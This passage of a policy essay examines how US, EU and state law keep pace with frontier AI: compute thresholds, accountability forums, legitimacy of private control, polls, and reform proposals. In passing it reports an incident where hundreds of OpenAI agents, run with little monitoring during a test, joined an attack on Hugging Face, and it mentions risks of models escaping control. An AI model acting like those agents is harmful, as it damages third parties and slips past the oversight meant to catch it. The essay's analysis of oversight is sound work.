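| Commerce's letter about Fable 5 | No public draft | None | None |
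| Anthropic's new scaling policy, February 2026 | No public draft | None, and no outside enforcer | None |

California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in September 2024. Legislators introduced its successor, SB 53, in January 2025, and the governor signed it that September. California took 694 days from the introduction of SB 1047 to get a frontier safety law into force. Other states could then borrow from that law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois had passed its own frontier bill before the federal draft appeared in June 2026, little more than eight months after California's governor signed SB 53.

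The last three rows look fast partly because regulatory lag leaves out the time officials and executives spend drafting and arguing in private. But Commerce's letter came only three days after Fable 5's release, so the private work cannot have taken long unless officials started before the launch.

Comparing seven weeks with five years also exaggerates how much faster developers move. Seven weeks is the gap between records set by several competing companies, while five years is the time one law took from start to finish. Taken together, the American states pass roughly two AI laws a week. A single new model can also take years from start to finish, because someone has to build the data centre first. OpenAI released GPT-5 almost two and a half years after GPT-4.

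Developers still have an advantage, because they release many improved versions between generations without needing anyone's consent. A legislature usually has to repeat most of the procedure to correct a law.

### How a compute threshold ages

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ training operations, while California, New York and the FRONTIER Act use 10²⁶. A fixed threshold gradually covers more models as companies buy more chips, but it can also miss capable models as training methods improve.

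When EU negotiators chose 10²⁵ in December 2023, GPT-4 and perhaps two other models exceeded it. Epoch AI counted more than 30 by June 2025. The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no known model was that large. By the time SB 53 became law, Epoch AI estimated that at least three were: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't count reliably today because developers seldom publish how much compute they used for training, and Epoch AI's table has no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5.

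The same table shows how loosely training compute now tracks capability.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Capability score | Above the EU threshold? | Above the US threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
| Mistral Large 2 (November 2024) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 129 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 138 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
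| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 150 | No | No |

If these estimates are right, the American threshold covers GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, which scores 12 points higher. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is only 3 per cent below the EU's threshold, which is well within the error of such an estimate, so the model may exceed it.

Better training methods explain much of this. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. After three years at that rate, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in December 2023 would now need about 4 × 10²³, roughly 23 times less. The researchers' range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the reduction could be anywhere from 6 to about 150 times.

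OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, for example, scores about 11 points higher than GPT-4, although its training used about 1/38 as much compute. It may have been trained partly on answers from larger models, and its compute figure doesn't include the training of those models.

Another gap is the compute used to answer questions. The FRONTIER Act's text, as published by the US House of Representatives, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but not this compute. A developer can therefore improve a model's results by using more compute on each answer without bringing the model any closer to the Act's threshold. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, uses more compute on each answer than GPT-5.5 and scores 2.7 points higher, about as much as the frontier gains in ten weeks.

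Compute thresholds are still useful. A developer can calculate a training run's compute before it starts, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until there is a model to test. A threshold also spares small companies, which could never afford a run that large, from proving that their models are harmless. It works best as a first filter, with some way to add dangerous models that fall below it.

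The European Commission can put an individual model under the EU's stricter rules even if its training compute is below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and can change that threshold without a new law. California's technology department has to recommend updates every year from January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review the threshold at least every two years, and a change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after they published it. They would have to consider gains in efficiency but could not lower the threshold in response.

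### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the gap between technology and law the "pacing problem". In a 2011 book, he traced it to two causes: legislators write many laws as if the technology will stay roughly the same, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at updating them. A compute threshold that becomes outdated is a clear example of the first cause.

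David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know which changes it needs. Once its harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Faster legislation would ease the pacing problem but could make the Collingridge dilemma worse. If the EU had passed the Commission's proposal within a year, its AI law would have predated ChatGPT and lacked specific rules for the models behind it. The slow negotiations gave legislators time to notice that omission.

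Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can correct later. For frontier AI, this supports keeping a new model on the developer's servers at first, because nobody can recall published weights. It also suggests caution about long financial commitments, such as OpenAI's 20-year data centre leases in Ohio. Once lenders and local budgets depend on such a project, officials will find it harder to impose a rule that makes it unprofitable.

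### Do laws need to keep up with every record?

An overall capability record is weak evidence of danger. GPT-6 Astra took the overall lead with 166 points, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software tasks by 164 to 167. A regulator worried about hacking might care more about the software scores than the overall lead.

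The count of records can also miss an important model. Claude Mythos Preview, which only invited partners could use, doesn't appear among the record holders. Yet 21 large organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities that June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The timing suggests AI found many of them, although it doesn't prove Mythos did. Companies also use models internally before release, so some effects begin before any public record.

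Legislators can partly avoid falling behind by writing duties that don't depend on a particular technology. Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT four months after its release, using a privacy law the EU had adopted in 2016. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks whatever their next model can do. But people argue about what broad wording covers. Commerce applied a 2018 export law to Fable 5 within days, but lawyers still dispute whether answering a prompt is an export.

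Much of the lag also occurs only once, because a slow legislature can create a fast procedure and decide in advance who will supervise it. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests within a month of gaining the power to enforce them. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a dangerous model immediately. Congress would receive every such order, along with a report twice a year on how Commerce used the power (Trahan's office, 2026).

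Some of the delay is useful, because courts and opponents are more likely to accept a rule if the people it affects had a chance to speak first. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor asked a group of academics for advice, and their report helped shape SB 53. Anthropic, which had given the earlier bill only lukewarm support, endorsed the new one.

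Rules adopted without that process can disappear just as quickly. Biden's 2023 executive order lasted less than 15 months, and BIS dropped its AI Diffusion Rule four months after issuing it. In both cases a new president reversed his predecessor's policy, so the election probably mattered at least as much as how officials made the rules. Had the rules been laws, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal them.

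The pacing problem is therefore most serious for harms that spread quickly and are hard to reverse. If lawmakers require protection against theft two years late, someone could steal a dangerous model in the meantime, and passing the law afterwards would not recover it. The same delay in requiring summaries of training data is irritating for authors, but most can still claim compensation later.

### Is procedure or politics to blame?

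Legislatures can act quickly when enough of their members want to. In March 2021, five weeks before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission proposed a digital certificate for COVID-19 vaccinations and tests. The same Parliament and national governments had to approve the certificate rules, which began to apply 106 days after the proposal. The rules were shorter and simpler than the AI Act, but that alone can't explain a gap of more than 1,800 days. Governments also wanted to save the summer travel season.

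The EU also postponed AI rules faster than it made them. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. It had to be in force before August 2026, when the duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have started.

In 2024, the US Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. President Biden signed it 50 days after the bill's introduction. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly postponed its enforcement, so its quick passage did not lead to quick enforcement.

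The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, became law on 19 May 2025, four months after senators reintroduced it. Only two House members voted against it. It helped that few people would defend such images in public and that large technology companies supported the bill. As of August 2026, it was the only enacted law in Steptoe's (2026) selective list of federal AI legislation.

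Agreement on frontier AI is much harder to reach. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Its sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act in only 49 days, so drafting did not hold it up. A supporter quoted by Obernolte's office warned that "the window to get AI policy right is closing", but the disagreement about state laws remained.

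The delay between adoption and enforcement also depends on political choices. California gave developers 94 days to prepare for SB 53. New York's legislature had planned to give them 90 days under the RAISE Act, but the governor's amendments moved the start to January 2027, more than a year after she signed it. By then, the largest developers will have been meeting similar duties in California for a year, so they have little need for the extra preparation time.

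Procedure still matters because it can let a fairly small group of opponents delay a law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees, and either could have held it up. In the Senate, 41 votes can also hold up a bill. The COVID-19 certificate and the TikTok law also had to pass several points where opponents could have delayed them, but too few people wanted to. Politics probably explains most of the difference between fast and slow laws.

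The next Congress will have to start again with the FRONTIER Act. If its members introduce the bill in early January 2027 and take as long as California did with SB 53, the president could sign it in late September. Large developers would then have up to a year to publish their frameworks. If a new model kept setting the record every seven weeks, about 13 more would take the lead between the bill's introduction and that deadline.

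## Can the public hold those who decide to account?

While Congress works on a federal law, chip makers, developers and officials keep making decisions that voters may want to question. By Bovens's definition, they are accountable only if a forum can question them, judge their answers and make them face consequences. The table applies this test to five actors as of early December 2026. "On paper only" means a forum could act on a decision about frontier models but is not known to have done so.

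| Actor | Forum | What the actor must disclose | Who can question it | Possible consequence | Has the forum acted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Its board, BIS, Congress | Accounts and major risks to investors; export details to BIS | Directors, investigators, committees | Fines, loss of licences, dismissal of the chief executive | Yes, on smuggling; no outside forum reviews which customers get chips first |
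| BIS | Congress; courts on narrow grounds | Reasons for public rules; licensing records if a committee demands them | Committees | A new law or a smaller budget | Partly: hearings and published records, but no new law |
| A frontier developer | Its board, California's attorney general, the EU's AI Office | Safety framework, model reports, serious incidents | The same three | Fines; in the EU, withdrawal of a model | On paper only, apart from the AI Office's requests for information |
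| An executive who controls a company, such as Mark Zuckerberg | The board; courts if shareholders sue | Shareholdings and pay | Directors, shareholders, committees | Damages; dismissal by directors whom he can replace | On paper only |
| Congress | Voters; courts | Bills, votes and campaign donations | Voters and journalists | Lost elections; a court can strike down a law | Yes, in November 2026, though AI was one issue among many |

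Lawmakers at a congressional hearing question and judge witnesses but seldom penalise them. After Huang's Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, said his actions showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted", AP reports. The committee could not fine Nvidia or change its sales, so she called on Congress to pass laws.

Executives who control their companies answer mainly to other shareholders, whose interests differ from the public's. In July 2025, Zuckerberg and other current and former Meta directors settled a lawsuit in which shareholders had sought to make them repay the company $8 billion for what privacy violations had cost it. The users whose data was involved had no part in the case.

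### Decisions that no outside forum can judge

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and publicly explained why, but nobody outside the company could overrule the decision. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, but not one that properly publishes a weaker framework and its reasons. Anthropic's board could have objected, although it also had to consider the company's position against competitors.

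OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up their own forum, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026), an opinion article, describes plans for SAFA to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. SAFA would have no such agency above it, and Austin doubts that it will get one.

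SAFA could still be an improvement. Rival developers know which questions to ask and would gain from exposing each other's mistakes. But they also share an interest in mild penalties, since any of them may have the next incident. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) finds a wider pattern of companies imitating public institutions to make their power more acceptable. It argues that such bodies may improve procedure, but that no political community has authorised them.

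### Forums that lack the facts

Three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine OpenAI or restrict its models. The Office did not know enough to decide whether to use that power, so it first had to send formal requests for information.

Congress had even less information, because no general federal law required incident reports. Its committees can subpoena documents, but they have to know an incident happened before they can ask about it.

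Sometimes the developer doesn't have the answer either. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told AP that with AI models "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". If a company's researchers cannot explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack, its chief executive cannot explain it under oath. A forum can still ask why the company ran the agents with so little monitoring.

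### Public decisions without clear reasons

The Trump administration handled safety cooperation between AI companies publicly at nearly every step, but it is hard to find a consistent rule in what it did. Developers had said that antitrust law was the main obstacle to coordinating on safety. Austin recounts that in September 2026, Trump threatened them with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI down. Trump then signed the White House Accord, which provides for regular meetings where the companies set safety standards together.

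The next morning, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to the Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relationship with the same companies.

Austin suspects that the administration wants to allow the cooperation it likes and keep antitrust enforcement as a threat against a slowdown. The evidence for this is mixed. The FTC had opened its investigation weeks before the Accord, and it concerns harm to consumers rather than antitrust. Ferguson's two roles are a problem, however, because a company cannot tell whether it is dealing with an investigator or a negotiator. The companies cannot safely treat the Accord as permission, since state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue under antitrust law too.

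Commerce's unexplained letter about Fable 5 had a similar defect.

### Does private control of AI lack legitimacy?

Better forums would not satisfy critics who think companies have no right to make some of these decisions. The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in his work on power and AI that it matters what power is for, how people use it and who holds it. OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra have a good purpose, which is to keep advanced hacking tools from criminals, and OpenAI published a procedure, though it followed only part of it. But no public body authorized OpenAI to choose which security specialists get the less restricted version.

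In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that technology companies increasingly govern people, sometimes on behalf of states and sometimes because states have failed to act. He says people are then entitled to the information they need to check whether that power is legitimate. He also accepts that if companies did not fill the gap responsibly, nobody else would in the near future. His argument therefore supports giving private power a proper basis, but does not necessarily require companies to stop setting rules immediately.

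Legal scholar Gilad Abiri applies a similar argument to the documents that set out how a model should behave. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution". *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) calls this a promising start but says it will not make the model's authority legitimate. The later essay *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) identifies a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide the principles. Publishing the constitution does not fix this, because transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization".

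In 2023, Anthropic tested a more democratic method with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The model did about as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics tests and showed less bias. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse, but Anthropic still decides what goes into Claude's constitution.

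In a 2022 article, the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that technology companies can strengthen transparency and accountability in global AI governance, but lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic. On this view, Anthropic's Risk Reports are useful to a public that wants to govern AI, but publishing them does not give Anthropic a mandate.

These arguments are most persuasive when a company's choice affects people who cannot avoid it. Hugging Face, for example, could not opt out of OpenAI's experiment, whereas a user who dislikes Claude's manners can choose another model.

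### Replies to the critics

Johannes Himmelreich, also a philosopher, rejects the idea that more people should take part in more decisions about AI. In "Against 'Democratizing AI'", he makes five objections:

- Most decisions about AI do not need this kind of public authorisation.
- Participation duplicates the work of existing institutions, such as legislatures.
- It takes time and money, which gives an advantage to people who have both.
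- Participants can overlook moral problems and create new ones.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

The objection that public participation takes too many resources is hard to answer for frequent decisions. Anthropic's scaling policy went through four versions in about three months, and few citizens would have time to study each one. The first objection is weaker for frontier models, because some of the risks fall on people who never chose to use them. Himmelreich wants the agencies that carry out public decisions to become more democratic, and he does not defend leaving everything to companies. His view is compatible with a law such as the FRONTIER Act but fits poorly with private letters from Commerce.

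Another reply is that the public has already consented. Customers choose to pay for ChatGPT or Claude and can stop at any time. Voters elected Trump, and an elected Congress passed the export control law that his officials use. This argument is stronger for officials than for companies. The Commerce Department has a legal mandate, which it may have exceeded, and a new president could reverse its decisions. OpenAI has no comparable mandate from Americans who never bought a subscription.

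The mandate is also broad. Congress passed the export control law four years before ChatGPT, and people who voted for Trump in 2024 may have cared mainly about prices or immigration. Trump cannot run for a third term, so voters can punish only his party, as they did in November.

The most serious reply is that a state with full control of frontier AI would be more dangerous than several competing companies. A government could use the models to watch its citizens or plan military operations, and unlike a company, it has police and prisons. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. If the Pentagon had owned the model, nobody outside the government could have refused. China's party-state already has much of the control that critics of state control fear.

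Registered American voters were more worried about Big Tech than about the government in a June survey by Fox News, *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). But they were judging the current government, which does not run the most capable models itself.

This fear is a good reason to divide power over AI, but not to exempt companies from scrutiny. Anthropic's refusal led to a punishment that a judge in California later found unlawful, so the company needed an independent court to protect it. Abiri's demand for public authority also needs a qualification, because giving the Pentagon, a public institution, the final say over Claude would not be the democratic control he has in mind.

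### What pollsters asked

Most Americans want AI companies to slow down and meet outside standards. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives the detailed answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports answers to a similar question from February. The table also uses Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* and a British survey by two research organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The Wall Street Journal's figures come from Austin, who gives no exact wording, sample size or date. The questions are paraphrased.

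| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC | US adults, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | Too quickly 63%, about right 19%, too slowly 2%, not sure 16% |
| Wall Street Journal | Americans, cited in October 2026 | Do you favour immediate federal regulation? A pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place? | Regulation 57%, pause 63% |
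| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if it slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? | The industry 28%, states 26%, Congress 24%, the president 11% |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing Institutes | 3,513 UK residents, late 2024 | How important is it that the government or regulators can stop an AI product that risks serious harm? | Important 88% |

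The results on pace look reliable, since two pollsters got nearly the same share for "too fast" seven months apart, although only Pew reported a sizeable "not sure" group. People without a firm view may therefore tend to pick "about right" or "too slow" when they have to choose.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the wording of the question. The Wall Street Journal found 63 per cent in favour. A Quinnipiac University poll gave people four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred slowing down. Many people who accept a pause in one poll may prefer something milder.

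*The AI Safety Majority*, by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, tests the effect of wording more clearly. Among 1,007 likely voters, 57 per cent wanted to ban a local data centre if the alternative was one without AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 per cent when the alternative had mandatory safeguards.

People also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 US adults conducted from 16 to 18 September. Most wanted to slow AI development, but most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too or remained well behind.

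### Can a poll show a lack of consent?

Polls can show that companies and officials are moving faster than most people would like, but not that people reject their authority to decide. The 67 per cent of Americans who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll did not necessarily think that he lacked the right to handle it, just as someone who voted against a president may dislike his policies and still accept his right to make them.

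The Fox question about oversight bears more directly on authority. No group won a majority, but more voters chose the industry than Congress. That poll came before the incidents of summer 2026. By late September, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust has not turned into trust in politicians. About four in ten people trusted neither party on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

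The 86 per cent support for independent standards suggests that a law requiring them would be popular. It is not enough to support Austin's broader claim that a few officials have replaced the will of the people with their own preferences. It also doesn't settle who should write the standards, how strict they should be or how much delay people would accept.

High approval would not settle the legitimacy debate either. Even if 64 per cent of Americans were happy with the pace of AI, Lazar could still ask who gave developers the right to set it.

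### People affected without a vote

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, but their government can cut everyone else off from most leading models. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, a user in Toronto and a user in Texas both lost access. Only the Texan could complain to their member of Congress and vote in November, even though the letter was aimed at foreigners.

Foreign users are also in a weak position in court. Congress exempted export control decisions from most ordinary lawsuits against agencies, which leaves mainly claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no constitutional rights. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the letter, is an American company, and a Canadian company in its position would have had fewer arguments.

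Political theorists disagree about who should have a say in such decisions. Under the "all-subjected principle", the people who have to obey a rule should have a say in it. Commerce's letter bound Anthropic, so a strict reading of the principle leaves out the foreign users whom the letter cut off. The "all-affected principle" includes them because it gives a say to everyone whose interests are at stake. But if AI could cause a global catastrophe, as some developers warn, that means nearly everyone on Earth, and no election could give all of them a vote on each model.

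People without a vote can still benefit from a chance to comment. A data centre operator in Malaysia can comment on the new American rule on remote access, and BIS may learn something from the response. Nobody outside the government had that chance with the Fable letter. People who cannot vote therefore lose the most when officials choose a private letter over a public rule.

Americans are sometimes in the same position. They cannot vote in European Parliament elections, but a developer that changes its safeguards to satisfy the EU may make the same change worldwide. Children cannot vote either, though their parents can vote and sue for them, as the parents of the 16-year-old did in the case against OpenAI.

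In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in early 2025, a median of 53 per cent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. Several of the countries were EU members, which probably raised the EU's score. Foreign governments can bargain with Washington for their citizens, as G7 members did when they discussed access for "trusted partners" in Évian. Bargaining helps citizens of countries that have something to offer in return, while people elsewhere depend on whatever access the US government and the developers allow.

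## Which reforms would give the public more say?

The five proposals below either come with detailed plans or have been tried in other fields. Some would let an outside body overrule a developer. Others would give such a body the facts it needs, or require officials to explain their decisions.

### A legal power to block a dangerous model

Two days before Commerce's letter about Fable 5, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposed that the US government treat frontier models like aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they carry passengers. Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside his essay. It would work in four steps:

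1. A developer tests its models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The duty applies if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research.
2. An outside evaluator reviews the developer's risk report and publishes an opinion.
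3. A government agency looks for specific failings: missing documents, an unqualified or conflicted evaluator, too little time or access for the evaluator, or a finding that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk despite its safeguards.
4. The agency seeks a fine, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

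The framework also lists ways to restrain the agency. Congress could make it go to court for every penalty, or forbid it from acting on its own estimate of the risk. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard.

Anthropic has since sent members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The table compares it with two bills already before the House. The details come from Trahan's office and the text of Ted Lieu's shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

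| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who stops the model | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| When | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An imminent risk on a similar scale | After an incident, such as 10 deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control |
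| Developer's defence | Argues its case before the judge | Fast hearing, then the courts | Petition within 48 hours; court review within 60 days |
| Time limit | Not known | 45 or 90 days, renewable after a new finding | None |

All three would address the secrecy of the Fable letter to some degree, though Lieu's bill would do the least. A developer's petition would not suspend the shutdown order, and the developer would lose if the department didn't answer within five days. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the incident that gave the bill its urgency might not have triggered it.

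A regulator with the power to block a product can force its maker to fix it, as has happened in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing had to rewrite the flight-control software, and pilots needed new training. But the two crashes had already killed 346 people, the FAA had certified the model, and several other countries had grounded it sooner.

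Critics of the Trump administration worry more about favouritism than about slowness. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives two hypothetical examples: officials could secretly let the Republican Party use a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, or hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank still accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, provided the law requires disclosure and court review, and perhaps lets Congress overrule the decision. Amodei also asks for protection against political favouritism, so he and the think tank agree more than their tone suggests.

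Companies could also capture the process. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds weaken this charge because they exempt small competitors. The charge is stronger when it concerns who designs the tests. After the Fable letter, Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The choice of standard matters because probably no model could pass if any bypass of its safeguards counted as a failure, and hardly any would fail if only a proven route to mass death did.

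A law cannot stop an administration from favouring a company by never acting against it. The equal-treatment rule would help a developer that officials had singled out, because the developer could show a judge that similar models had been left alone, but it would not protect the public if officials ignored a dangerous model from a company they favoured. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would partly address this by requiring every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including a favoured company, to submit to Energy Department testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, so legislators could review how officials had used it before deciding whether to extend it.

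### Auditors and evaluators inside companies

A regulator can block a model only if it knows what the model can do. Amodei and Altman have promised to give outside evaluators regular access, and the White House Accord provides for auditors who report to each company's own board. Legislation could go further by specifying who pays the evaluators, whom they report to and what they may publish.

| | Who pays | Who receives the findings | What becomes public |
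| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | The developer | Commerce, the US attorney general and state attorneys general who sign up | A redacted report |
| FRONTIER Act: verification organisation | The developer | Commerce, within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No duty in the bill's official summary |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, or a common fund | The public and an agency | The evaluator's review, without confidential details |

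Under Anthropic's framework, the evaluator would see the full risk report, work with the company's most capable models and question staff. It would then publish whether it disagreed with the company's main claims and whether the company had redacted too much. It could also publish concerns about how the company had treated it during the review. These findings would help a parliament or regulator that currently has to start by asking what happened.

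Experience with financial auditing suggests that the main weakness of outside audits is that companies pay their own auditors. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. Congress then banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, required independent directors to hire the auditors, and created a public board to inspect them. But companies still pay for their own audits, and the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the average audit is probably better.

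Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with the state regulator, Esther Duflo and other economists assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Anthropic's framework suggests random assignment and pooled funding. The result may not carry over fully to AI, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model could escape control, whereas an inspector can check a smoke reading by measuring again.

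Placing evaluators inside a company can also compromise their independence. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf, and a congressional investigation later found that some of them had not passed on concerns about the 737 MAX. Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI would have a different employer, but they could still come to depend on the company's goodwill. The FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the verification organisations remained independent of the industry.

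There may also be too few good evaluators. Anthropic concedes that a mature evaluation industry does not exist. *A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) proposes that a market of auditors grow gradually, and warns of "audit and process theater" if nobody checks the auditors. Starting with the few largest developers would require fewer evaluators. AP quotes an institute that wants audits for all frontier developers, which would take longer to staff.

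### Letting an agency update the rules

Congress could set a law's aims and leave the technical details to an agency. The agency would consult the public on each rule, companies could challenge the rule in court, and Congress could overturn it with a new law.

The FRONTIER Act would give a new Commerce official 180 days to write each of three rules: what a safety framework must contain, who may work as a verifier, and which changes to a model or framework trigger new duties. Under the first rule, Anthropic could still revise its scaling policy as often as it liked, but it could no longer go below the public minimum, a limit that disclosure alone cannot impose. Lieu's bill would make Homeland Security update the definition of a covered AI system within 90 days and then every year. Anthropic also wants a yearly review, and suggests that capability may eventually need to replace training compute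 as the threshold.

At the pace since 2024, about four new models would take the capability lead in 180 days. Taking 180 days is still slow, but it is much faster than passing another law. American drug laws show how an agency can act without waiting for a new law. Chemists used to evade bans on fentanyl by slightly altering the molecule. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used a power Congress had given it years earlier to temporarily ban the whole family of fentanyl-like drugs. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025. Without that power, officials would have had to wait for Congress or ban the variants one at a time.

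Voters lose some direct control in exchange for this speed. They can vote out a legislator who weakens a threshold, but not an official who does so by rule. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so a vague grant of power may lead to years of litigation. The FRONTIER Act gives officials discretion mainly in the industry's favour, since they could only raise the Act's coverage thresholds. A better version would let officials move the thresholds in both directions and let Congress reject the changes within a fixed period.

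Carvão and colleagues propose that the government set the goal and that joint bodies, shared with industry and civil society, write the standards. The leadership of these bodies would rotate so that no company could dominate them, though rotation protects less well against an interest that all the companies share. In 49 interviews with technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff, they found wide agreement that the current system was inadequate but little agreement on what should replace it.

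### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. They hear from experts and opposing campaigners, discuss the question over several meetings and vote on recommendations.

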